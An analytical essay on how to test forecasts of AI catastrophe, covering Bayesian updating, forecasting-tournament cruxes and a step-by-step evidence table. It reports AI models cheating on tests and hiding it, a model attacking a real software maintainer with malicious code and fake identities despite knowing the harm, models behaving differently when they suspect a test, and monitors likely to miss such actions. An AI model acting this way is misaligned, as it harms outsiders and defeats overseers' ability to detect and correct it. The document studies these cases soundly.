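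MIRI makes one dated prediction. In *The Problem*, it says it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. This can be tested only loosely, and not until the 2040s. It also only concerns when such AI will arrive, and many people who expect AI to turn out well would make the same prediction.

### How far the replies go

One answer from defenders of the alarming view is that if a claim can't be tested, its denial can't be either. This is correct for two rival forecasts, because an observation that is equally likely under both favours neither. Optimists therefore can't call the doom argument untestable and also say that the evidence has refuted it.

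The reply does not excuse vague claims. "AI may turn out to be dangerous in ways nobody can foresee" is compatible with anything that happens, whereas "Newer models will cheat less often than older ones" could turn out to be false, so anyone who bases a reassuring forecast on it risks being wrong. The reply also doesn't justify confidence. If no observation can separate two forecasts, people are left with the beliefs they started with, which can't justify a probability of 95% or 0.1% without some other argument. Readers should be most suspicious of high confidence in a claim that nobody can check.

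Another answer is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A novice who plays a strong chess program will lose, although nobody can say which moves the program will make. But people are confident of that result because such programs have won thousands of earlier games. An observer would also expect early signs of it, such as the novice losing pieces. Someone who is sure of the endpoint for AI should be able to name similar early signs.

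Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now of the organisation Resolution, gives a stronger reason for the lack of tests. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says the figure is imprecise and reflects several fundamental disputes that he does not expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course. Part of his reasoning, as Tom Reed summarises it from an interview, is that AI companies have plausible plans for aligning superintelligence, but all the evidence for them comes from models that are still less capable than people in important respects.

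Some dangers have no early symptoms, as when a person carries HIV for years and feels well. But doctors know about this silent phase because they have followed many patients through the whole course of the disease, and they have a blood test that detects the virus in the meantime. Nobody has seen the whole course with AI, so a silent phase there is a hypothesis that needs support. Irving's point also weakens the evidence on both sides, because if good behaviour in today's models reveals little about superintelligence, so does bad behaviour.

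Irving is probably right that no decisive test will come in time. This is a reason for governments not to wait for one, and it explains why his estimate is so uncertain, but it does not show that the right number is 50% rather than 5%. There may still be weaker signs. In Reed's summary, Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but allows that it might take 10 to 20. His largest uncertainty is whether models will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgement and long-term planning. People can measure that gap every year. If it stays wide, Irving should expect slower progress and lower his probability for the next decade.

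The view of MIRI's critics can also be tested. Barnett and colleagues believe that developers will make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, noticing problems and fixing them. They say this is how language models became more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Their view becomes less likely if faults that developers thought they had fixed keep returning in more capable models, and more likely if the fixes hold. Yudkowsky and Soares would give less weight to fixes that hold, because they see a gap between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI strong enough to succeed, and they think a method has to work on the first try once AI has crossed it. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle range in which AI systems are like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world.

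A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Barnett and colleagues accept only empirical evidence in their essay. This isn't quite fair, because they also respond to the theory with theoretical arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave people tastes that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to survive and reproduce. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI system. People can assess whether this reply is right without waiting for a superintelligence.

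### How much an observation should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She chooses an indicator, for example that by 2030 independent evaluators catch an AI system copying itself to avoid shutdown. She thinks this has an 80% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it is not. Her beliefs then divide into four parts:

| | Catastrophe coming | No catastrophe coming | Total |
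|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator appears | 16% | 32% | 48% |
| Indicator does not appear | 4% | 48% | 52% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Bayes' rule is to keep only the row that matches what happened, and to ask how much of it belongs to catastrophe:

P(C given indicator) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

P(C given no indicator) = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 8%

Seeing the indicator should raise her forecast from 20% to 33%, and not seeing it should lower it to 8%. She expects the first result with a probability of 48% and the second with a probability of 52%, so the average of her possible future forecasts is

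0.48 × 33.3% + 0.52 × 7.7% = 20%

The average equals the starting probability whatever numbers she uses. If she expected to be at 25% on average after the evaluators reported, she would have reason to be at 25% today.

A forecaster makes an error if every possible outcome would make them more worried. Some people say that an AI system that misbehaves in tests is dangerous, and that one that behaves well is hiding its intentions. Either claim can be reasonable alone, but if good behaviour is a sign of hidden intentions, bad behaviour has to be at least slightly reassuring. A forecaster who expects little harm can make the same error by taking every incident as proof that the safeguards catch problems, and every month without one as proof that there are no problems.

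The rule also applies to MIRI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that the warning signs of "weird alien drives" are already partly visible. If so, their absence would have counted against his view. Suppose he thinks incidents like those seen so far had a 90% chance of occurring if AI systems have such drives and a 45% chance if they don't. Seeing the incidents then doubles the odds that AI systems have such drives, while seeing none would have divided those odds by 5.5. A forecaster who accepts the doubling should be able to say that seeing no incidents would have made him much less worried.

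An event's occurrence and its absence need not change the forecast by the same amount. If an event has only a 5% chance of happening but would raise the forecast from 20% to 60%, its absence should lower the forecast only to about 18%. A forecaster can also become more worried for several years in a row without making an error, as long as each year's news could have gone the other way.

The 80% and the 40% are judgments, and the result depends on them. If the indicator has a 70% chance of appearing even when no catastrophe is coming, seeing it raises the forecast only from 20% to 22%. Many arguments about AI incidents are about that chance. One person may think a model would hardly ever try to avoid shutdown unless something had gone badly wrong, while another thinks testers can get almost any model to do it if they try hard enough. These two should draw different conclusions from the same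 report until they agree on how often harmless models behave this way.

Related indicators can mislead if they are counted as separate evidence. Three independent indicators, each twice as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, would raise a 20% forecast to 67%. If all three reflect one underlying fact, such as a general improvement in AI agents, the forecast should rise only to 33%.

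### Measuring how useful an indicator is

An indicator with a high likelihood ratio is of little use if it is very unlikely to occur. An AI system announcing a plan to exterminate humanity and seizing a missile base would be very strong evidence, but this is so unlikely to happen first that people would learn almost nothing by waiting for it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point to explain why forecasting researchers use value of information, a measure that accounts for both how likely an indicator is and how far it would move the forecast.

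The measure starts from how uncertain a forecaster is. For a probability x, the uncertainty in bits is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

It is zero when the forecaster is sure either way and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. If p is the present forecast, q the chance that the indicator appears, and p₁ and p₀ the forecasts after it appears or fails to appear, then

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

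The value of the information is the amount of uncertainty the forecaster expects the answer to remove. The forecaster with the 20% estimate starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty and expects to have 0.64 bits after learning whether evaluators caught a system copying itself. The difference, 0.08 bits, is about 11% of her starting uncertainty. If the indicator appears, she will be less certain than before, because 33% is closer to an even chance than 20% is, but she expects her uncertainty to fall on average across the two outcomes.

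Researchers usually report the percentage because people with very low forecasts have little uncertainty to remove and would otherwise always score near zero. A score of 100% would mean the indicator removes all uncertainty about the question.

### What happened when the two sides looked for indicators together

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to find observations that would change their minds. The project appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven experts in AI-related fields who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, debated online and on video calls, and proposed "cruxes", the questions whose answers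 would change their forecasts the most. Most of the answers were due by 2030.

Hardly anyone changed sides. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason for their changes. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed.

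The cruxes were not expected to do much more. The researchers calculated that one of the best would be expected to close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap when it resolves in 2030. A single question can do so little because the two sides' forecasts are so far apart. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic has to multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 208. The sceptic would have to see about eight independent indicators, each twice as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A concerned participant would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to go from 20% to 0.12%.

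One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who gave little weight to theoretical arguments said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group said it would be less worried if AI progressed for years without one. This is a good indicator because each side has named a result that would count against its own view.

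Other popular topics, including near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities, were much weaker cruxes. The longer-range forecasts may explain why. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so the arrival of powerful AI can't settle much between them. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. They gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

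The result suggests that most of the disagreement will remain in 2030 even if every question has a clear answer, but it does not support the charge that neither view is testable. Some questions may turn out to be ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether one criterion required only that copies of an AI system restart automatically when someone shuts one down, or that the system could break into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder. People who thought they had agreed on a test could find in 2030 that they had interpreted it differently.

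### Finding indicators by interview

The institute also tried to find better questions by interviewing people individually. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) report 24 interviews of about an hour, 21 with experts and three with superforecasters. Each person first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as a fall in population below 5,000. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate a lot, usually working through successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The chain of events and conditional probabilities forms a "conditional tree".

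The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with written criteria. Eight superforecasters scored all 75 at about a minute each, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. For comparison, they also scored popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant. Platform questions about AI playing chess and making films scored lowest and provided almost no evidence about extinction.

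A separate group of 11 concerned experts scored some of the questions too. They gave extinction an average probability of about 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The table gives the share of each group's uncertainty that a question would be expected to remove:

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
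| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost (by 2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers have to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| No AGI exists that experts consider aligned (by 2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The sample is too small to rank the questions reliably, because one unusual answer can decide a score. The 3.55% in the top row is an average that depends mostly on one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For this person, the question would remove 25% of the uncertainty, because half of the extinction risk they saw was in worlds where the event happens. Most of the others would have changed their forecasts little or not at all. After correcting for the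 number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions within either group. A question they had picked at random from the bottom half of the first round came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

The main finding is more robust, because the published scores imply that the interview questions for 2030 would still be at least six times as informative as the platform ones without the question in the top row. But all the people behind this comparison were sceptics, and the concerned experts rated one platform question, on human-level intelligence, very highly. The platforms had also never tried to choose questions that would be informative about extinction. It is reasonable to conclude that asking experts what would change their minds produces better indicators than picking popular questions does, but another group might not find the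 same ninefold difference. The indicators are also weak, since the average interview question for 2030 would remove only about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty.

The scores also depend on people predicting their own future opinions. Until the questions resolve, nobody will know whether a forecaster who promised to move from 0.1% to 10% will do it. Conditional forecasts are also hard to make, and many participants contradicted themselves at first. For example, someone who gives an event a 10% chance, and extinction a 20% chance if that event happens, must put the overall chance of extinction at 2% or higher, so an overall forecast of 1% is inconsistent. A reader can run this check on any forecast with a named indicator.

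The last row of the table shows another problem. Having no aligned AGI by 2070 could mean either that AGI exists but is not aligned, or that nobody has built it. The experts became more worried on average when they imagined this result, but the superforecasters became less worried, perhaps because they took it to mean that there was no AGI. A better question would be whether AGI is aligned, given that it exists.

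The interviewers also noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, when more ordinary events would often have been more informative. AI does not yet solve this problem reliably. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models for questions whose answers would help predict 293 events with active prediction markets, and measured how far the market price moved when each question resolved. For the best models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the price moved only slightly more than it did at random times. More capable models did better, so newer ones may well find more useful indicators. But these markets had results within months, and nobody can check a model's suggestions about 2100 in the same way.

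### Putting an indicator into the forecast

A forecaster can make a long-range probability much easier to assess by adding two or three sentences about what would change it. For example, a forecaster might write: "I give AI a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036. I think there is an even chance that by the end of 2028 at least two independent evaluators will report an AI system that can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. If they do, I will raise my estimate to 14%. If they don't, I will lower it to 6%." These numbers are invented, but the two revised estimates average to 10%, as they should when both outcomes are equally likely. A reader can disagree with any of the numbers, and will know by 2029 whether the forecaster should have raised or lowered the estimate.

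The same form works for a reassuring forecast. Someone who gives a 1% chance because developers will fix problems as they arise could name a rate of serious incidents, or a number of failed fixes, that would raise the forecast to 3%. If either kind of forecaster says that no evidence would change the forecast before the outcome is known, the reader can treat the number as a statement of the forecaster's starting assumptions and look for the arguments behind them.

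### Warning signs

The most common way for forecasters to avoid ever being wrong is to choose the indicators afterwards. Suppose there are 20 independent kinds of alarming event, each with a 10% chance of happening in a given year if AI is safe and a 20% chance if it is dangerous. If a forecaster publishes just one of them in advance and it happens, the odds that AI is dangerous double. But at least one of the 20 will happen in 88% of years if AI is safe and in 99% of years if it is dangerous. If the forecaster instead waits to see what happens and then calls it the predicted warning sign, the odds should rise by a factor of only about 1.1. Optimists can do the same with good news, since new models pass some test every year.

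Another warning sign is a date that changes without an explanation. Changing a date can be reasonable, and Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues have changed theirs since they published *AI 2027*. A forecaster who learns that progress is slower than expected should predict a later date. But the reader needs to know which observation caused the change and whether it affected the rest of the forecast. A forecaster who only ever changes the year is not letting evidence count against the prediction of catastrophe itself. If the argument for catastrophe depended on AI improving too fast for anyone to react, for example, slower progress should make catastrophe less likely as well as later.

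Forecasters can also redefine their terms. An alarmed forecaster might predict that AI will "escape human control" and later count a program that ran for an hour on the wrong server as an escape. A sceptic might say that AI will never "really reason" and raise the standard each time a model meets it. When a bad definition needs replacing, the forecaster should first report how the prediction did under the old wording, then give a probability for the new wording.

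## Checking the evidence behind each step

An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe gets from today's systems to mass death in several steps. Forecasters tend to write most about the steps they can document, so an assessor should list every step, including any the forecaster skipped.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a general chain of steps to start from. An AI system does something hazardous, this has real-world effects, the effects spread, and people fail to stop them before they become a catastrophe for civilisation. For extinction, efforts to survive and recover must also fail. In a gradual loss of control, people instead hand decisions to AI and later find they have no realistic way to take them back.

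Beside each step the assessor writes the best evidence for it, the best evidence against it, and one of three marks:

- Observed: somebody has recorded the thing that the step describes.
- Extrapolated: the step extends a measured pattern beyond the range of the measurements.
- Assumed: the step rests on argument or judgement alone.

A step may be true even if it is marked as assumed, or rare even if it is marked as observed. The mark has to apply to the specific version of the step that the argument requires. For example, people have observed AI systems deceiving people. But most stories in which AI seizes power require a system to deceive its own developers for months or years while they are looking for deception, and nobody has observed that.

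### What each kind of evidence can support

Measurements of what AI can do are the most solid evidence available, because other researchers can repeat them. Scott Alexander, a blogger, psychiatrist and co-author of *AI 2027*, relies on them heavily. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he points out that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in these skills. He adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This record is good evidence that models will be better next year, but weaker evidence for any particular level of ability in 2040. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no convincing argument for where. The trend is also no evidence of what AI systems will do with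 their abilities, however long it continues.

Tests of behaviour address that question, but they are harder to interpret. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a capability test only has to show what a model can do, whereas an alignment test has to show whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. This result shows that the problem is not limited to one company. It does not show how often models cheat in ordinary work, because testers choose demanding situations and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

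Real incidents avoid some of this artificiality. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the real internet. Such incidents prove that a kind of harm can happen, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because the public hears only about cases that somebody noticed and disclosed.

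A historical analogy can suggest how something might happen, but it applies to AI only if AI shares the feature that led to the original outcome. For example, the comparison with cars and planes holds only if people will survive the early faults of superintelligence, which is the point Barnett and colleagues dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares.

Theory can identify a danger before anyone has seen it. One well-known argument is that a system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running and acquires resources, so it might resist being switched off even though nobody wanted it to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as a conditional claim, since whether a capable AI seeks power depends on the system and the constraints on it. To get a probability from the argument, a forecaster also has to estimate how often its conditions will hold.

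Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers to rebut the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. More than half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The survey is good evidence against that theory, because most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. It is much weaker evidence that 10% is the right number. The researchers presumably based their opinions on the same trends, tests and theories as everyone else, so an assessor who has already counted those would partly count them twice by adding the survey.

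### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of 2026 began as a routine test of hacking ability. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, each of which had to obtain protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

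Models went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations in ten runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did not do it in any of their 44 runs.

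In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

Some of the circumstances make the behaviour less surprising. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the permitted limits, and nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because the model also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed.

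A more reassuring explanation is that Mythos 5 was confused. During the attack it described its targets as simulated characters, and an agent that harms someone it believes to be fictional may behave well once it knows the truth. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident in October with a simulated internet. They took the model's summary of its progress just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

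After about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed work with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The added information therefore changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With an added section that explicitly forbade the attack, it still continued in three runs out of 25.

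The researchers also examined the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Many were clearly invalid. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as evidence of a simulation, although many human programmers use them. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was unsound. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lack details of the training.

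To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they then gave eight models 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. Each challenge opened with an account of earlier failed attempts, the cyber filters were off, and all the tasks involved hacking, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack people in normal use.

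Mythos 5.1, the model's successor, attempted delivery in only 0.3% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might have acted differently on the real internet.

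This case is strong evidence for one step in a catastrophe argument, the claim that a capable AI system may knowingly harm outsiders to finish a task. "Knowingly" here means that the system gives the right answer when asked. Before 2026 a sceptic could reasonably have called this claim speculation. The case also gives some support to the claim that overseers will miss such behaviour. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July through general security monitoring. In a separate incident with a similar pattern, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

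The incident is not evidence for the later steps. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task its testers had set, so the case does not establish that AI systems have long-term goals of their own. No model tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack the institute's systems. One person's refusal blocked the malicious code, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The incident has almost no bearing on whether a future system could overcome organised resistance, let alone kill a large share of humanity.

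### Filling in the table

The table applies the procedure to one common argument, in which AI systems escape human control and kill most people. Another pathway, such as terrorists using AI to design a disease, would need its own table.

| Step | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable than people at most important tasks | Broad gains from each generation of models to the next | Progress may level off, and some knowledge requires slow experiments | Extrapolated |
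| Some systems harm people against their operators' wishes | The July 2026 incident and Anthropic's four cases | Unusual test conditions, and much lower rates in some newer models | Observed |
| Some systems pursue lasting goals of their own and hide them | The theory that power is useful for almost any goal | In the best-studied case the model was pursuing its assigned task | Assumed |
| Overseers fail to stop them | Three days before detection, and a monitor that would probably have missed a similar case | A human reviewer refused the code, and staff ended the runs quickly | Extrapolated |
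| They gain the means to kill a large share of humanity | Theoretical arguments about superintelligence | People are widely dispersed and can resist or adapt | Assumed |

Reasonable people could mark some of these steps differently. For example, a reader who thinks that three days of undetected activity reveals little about a determined superintelligence might mark the fourth step as assumed. The third and fifth steps matter most to the final number, because without them the evidence supports only a forecast of serious security incidents. A forecaster who gives a high probability of catastrophe should therefore devote most of the argument to those two steps. An assessor should write down the evidence before multiplying the probabilities of the steps, which has its own difficulties.

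### The argument that the probabilities are too unreliable

Some critics think that no table of this kind can justify a numerical forecast. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

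Induction starts from a base rate, which requires a reference class, or group of comparable cases. A car insurer, for example, uses similar drivers. Forecasters have proposed several reference classes for AI, including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these contains information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

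Deduction means calculating a probability from a trusted model of how the world works. It works well for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This is more trustworthy than extrapolating from the death tolls of past terrorist attacks to one that kills everyone, because the same physical laws apply to rocks of every size, whereas a plot to kill everyone differs from a bombing in more than scale. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

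The remaining method is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses that look like measurements. They cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. These answers differ by at least a factor of 100, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons rarely included a quantitative model. A good record on ordinary questions also cannot establish skill at judging very rare events.

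Their conclusion is more about what governments should do than about what people should believe. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting human extinction from AI as an academic exercise. They would also let officials use forecasts of nearer milestones, such as effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

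Defenders of numerical forecasts answer that people who refuse to give a probability still have an opinion about the size of the risk, but express it in words such as "negligible", which one reader may take to mean 5% and another one in a million. Stating a number makes the disagreement visible, and changing it prompts other people to ask why. Events without a good reference class can still be predictable. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion.

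The Ukraine example is good evidence that unique events can be forecast. It is less useful for judging forecasts of AI extinction, because forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and learned within weeks whether they were right. Forecasters must also give reasons if they are to be held accountable, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to object to a 10% estimate offered without any.

Their case is weakest where they recommend a policy. They write that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Evidence too weak to support an estimate of 10% is also too weak to support one of 0.01%. They favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but the same reader replied that a policy should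 also do well if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this in a footnote. They say that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, so they do not examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. That principle is defensible as a rule for when the state may use force, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. An official who adopts it still needs some idea of what happens if the sceptics are wrong.

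### Putting reassuring forecasts through the same procedure

A forecaster who predicts catastrophe has to support every step of at least one pathway to it. One who considers catastrophe very unlikely can focus on a single step if every pathway depends on it, but otherwise has to identify an obstacle on each pathway. The assessor should ask which steps that forecaster expects to fail and how strong the evidence for this is.

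Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued over this publicly in autumn 2026. After Alexander challenged him to a debate, Pinker (2026) argued in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that the dangers of AI are real but that predictions of doom may do more harm than good. His first argument, which Alexander quotes in his reply of 6 October, is against the idea of superintelligence. Pinker thinks doomsayers treat intelligence as a power that can grow without limit. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

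Alexander responds with a list of Pinker's earlier doubts. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 overcame them. In 2023 Pinker remarked that AI at the time could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

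An assessor can check any reassuring claim by writing down the date and the limit the claim relies on, then trying a current model on the same problem. If the model succeeds, the assessor should discard the evidence. Pinker's doubts about simple reasoning fail this check, so anyone still citing them against the first step of the table needs a new argument and should also ask why the old one looked convincing at the time.

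The Navier–Stokes result does not refute Pinker's point about observation and experiment, however, because mathematical proofs require no laboratory. His point also concerns a later step than the one Alexander is defending. An AI system could surpass every mathematician and still need months of trial and error to develop a weapon, which would give people time to notice. Evidence that AI greatly shortens research that depends on physical experiments would weaken this reassurance too.

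Alexander's estimate needs the same scrutiny. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is good evidence that AI will become more capable, but hardly any evidence that very capable AI will want to kill people or be able to. Most of the estimate must therefore come from steps that this record doesn't cover. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Robbins also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They disagree mainly about what kind of thing AI is.

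Marcus's denial in September 2026 that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is easier to support than a general assurance. The denial is correct if any one necessary step takes longer than about four years, even if every step is eventually possible. The table gives some support for this, since nobody has observed the third or fifth step. But the denial does not extend to later decades, so someone could agree with Marcus about 2030 and also accept Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by 2036.

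The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 supports Barnett and colleagues' view that developers will correct faults as they find them. It would be strong evidence if the newer model had not been so much better at recognising the test. Developers have been observed reducing bad behaviour in tests, but the claim that the improvement will hold outside tests, in far more capable systems, is an extrapolation.

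### When absence of evidence counts

Reassuring forecasts often rely on the absence of some sign of danger. That absence is evidence of safety only if the sign would probably have appeared by now had the danger been real. Humanity's survival to 2026 is therefore weak evidence, because we would probably have survived this long even if the danger were real.

A search makes absence more informative, to a degree that depends on how thorough it was. Suppose an assessor gives an even chance that current models would sabotage safety research if they had the opportunity, and then a set of tests finds no sabotage. If the tests would have caught it 90% of the time, the probability should fall from 50% to 9%. If they would have caught it only 30% of the time, because models behave well when they suspect a test, it should fall only to 41%. (Both figures assume that the tests never raise a false alarm.)

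UK AISI found that neither of two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute called this encouraging but insufficient, because it had tried a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models knew they were being tested. A test can also be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. A clean result after one day was therefore poor evidence that the model would behave well over weeks.

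Anthropic's search for further break-ins is a better example of how finding nothing can be informative. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth because the company had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

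The search found all four known cases, which is some evidence that the method works, though it could still miss a subtler one. The result is fairly good evidence that few similar break-ins remain undetected in those records. But the search could only find misconduct that left traces of internet access, so it gives forecasters little evidence about whether models conceal their goals.

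## Checking forecasts built from several probabilities

Once an assessor has listed the steps of an argument and the evidence for each, the next thing to check is the arithmetic. In a chain of conditional probabilities, the total for three steps A, B and C is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This equation is always true, but a forecaster can still choose the probabilities badly or forget that the catastrophe could happen in a way the chain leaves out.

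### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind concerns AI systems that seek power because power helps them achieve almost any objective. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises, and Carlsmith (2023) published their median answers beside his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each row of the table assumes that the rows above it are true.

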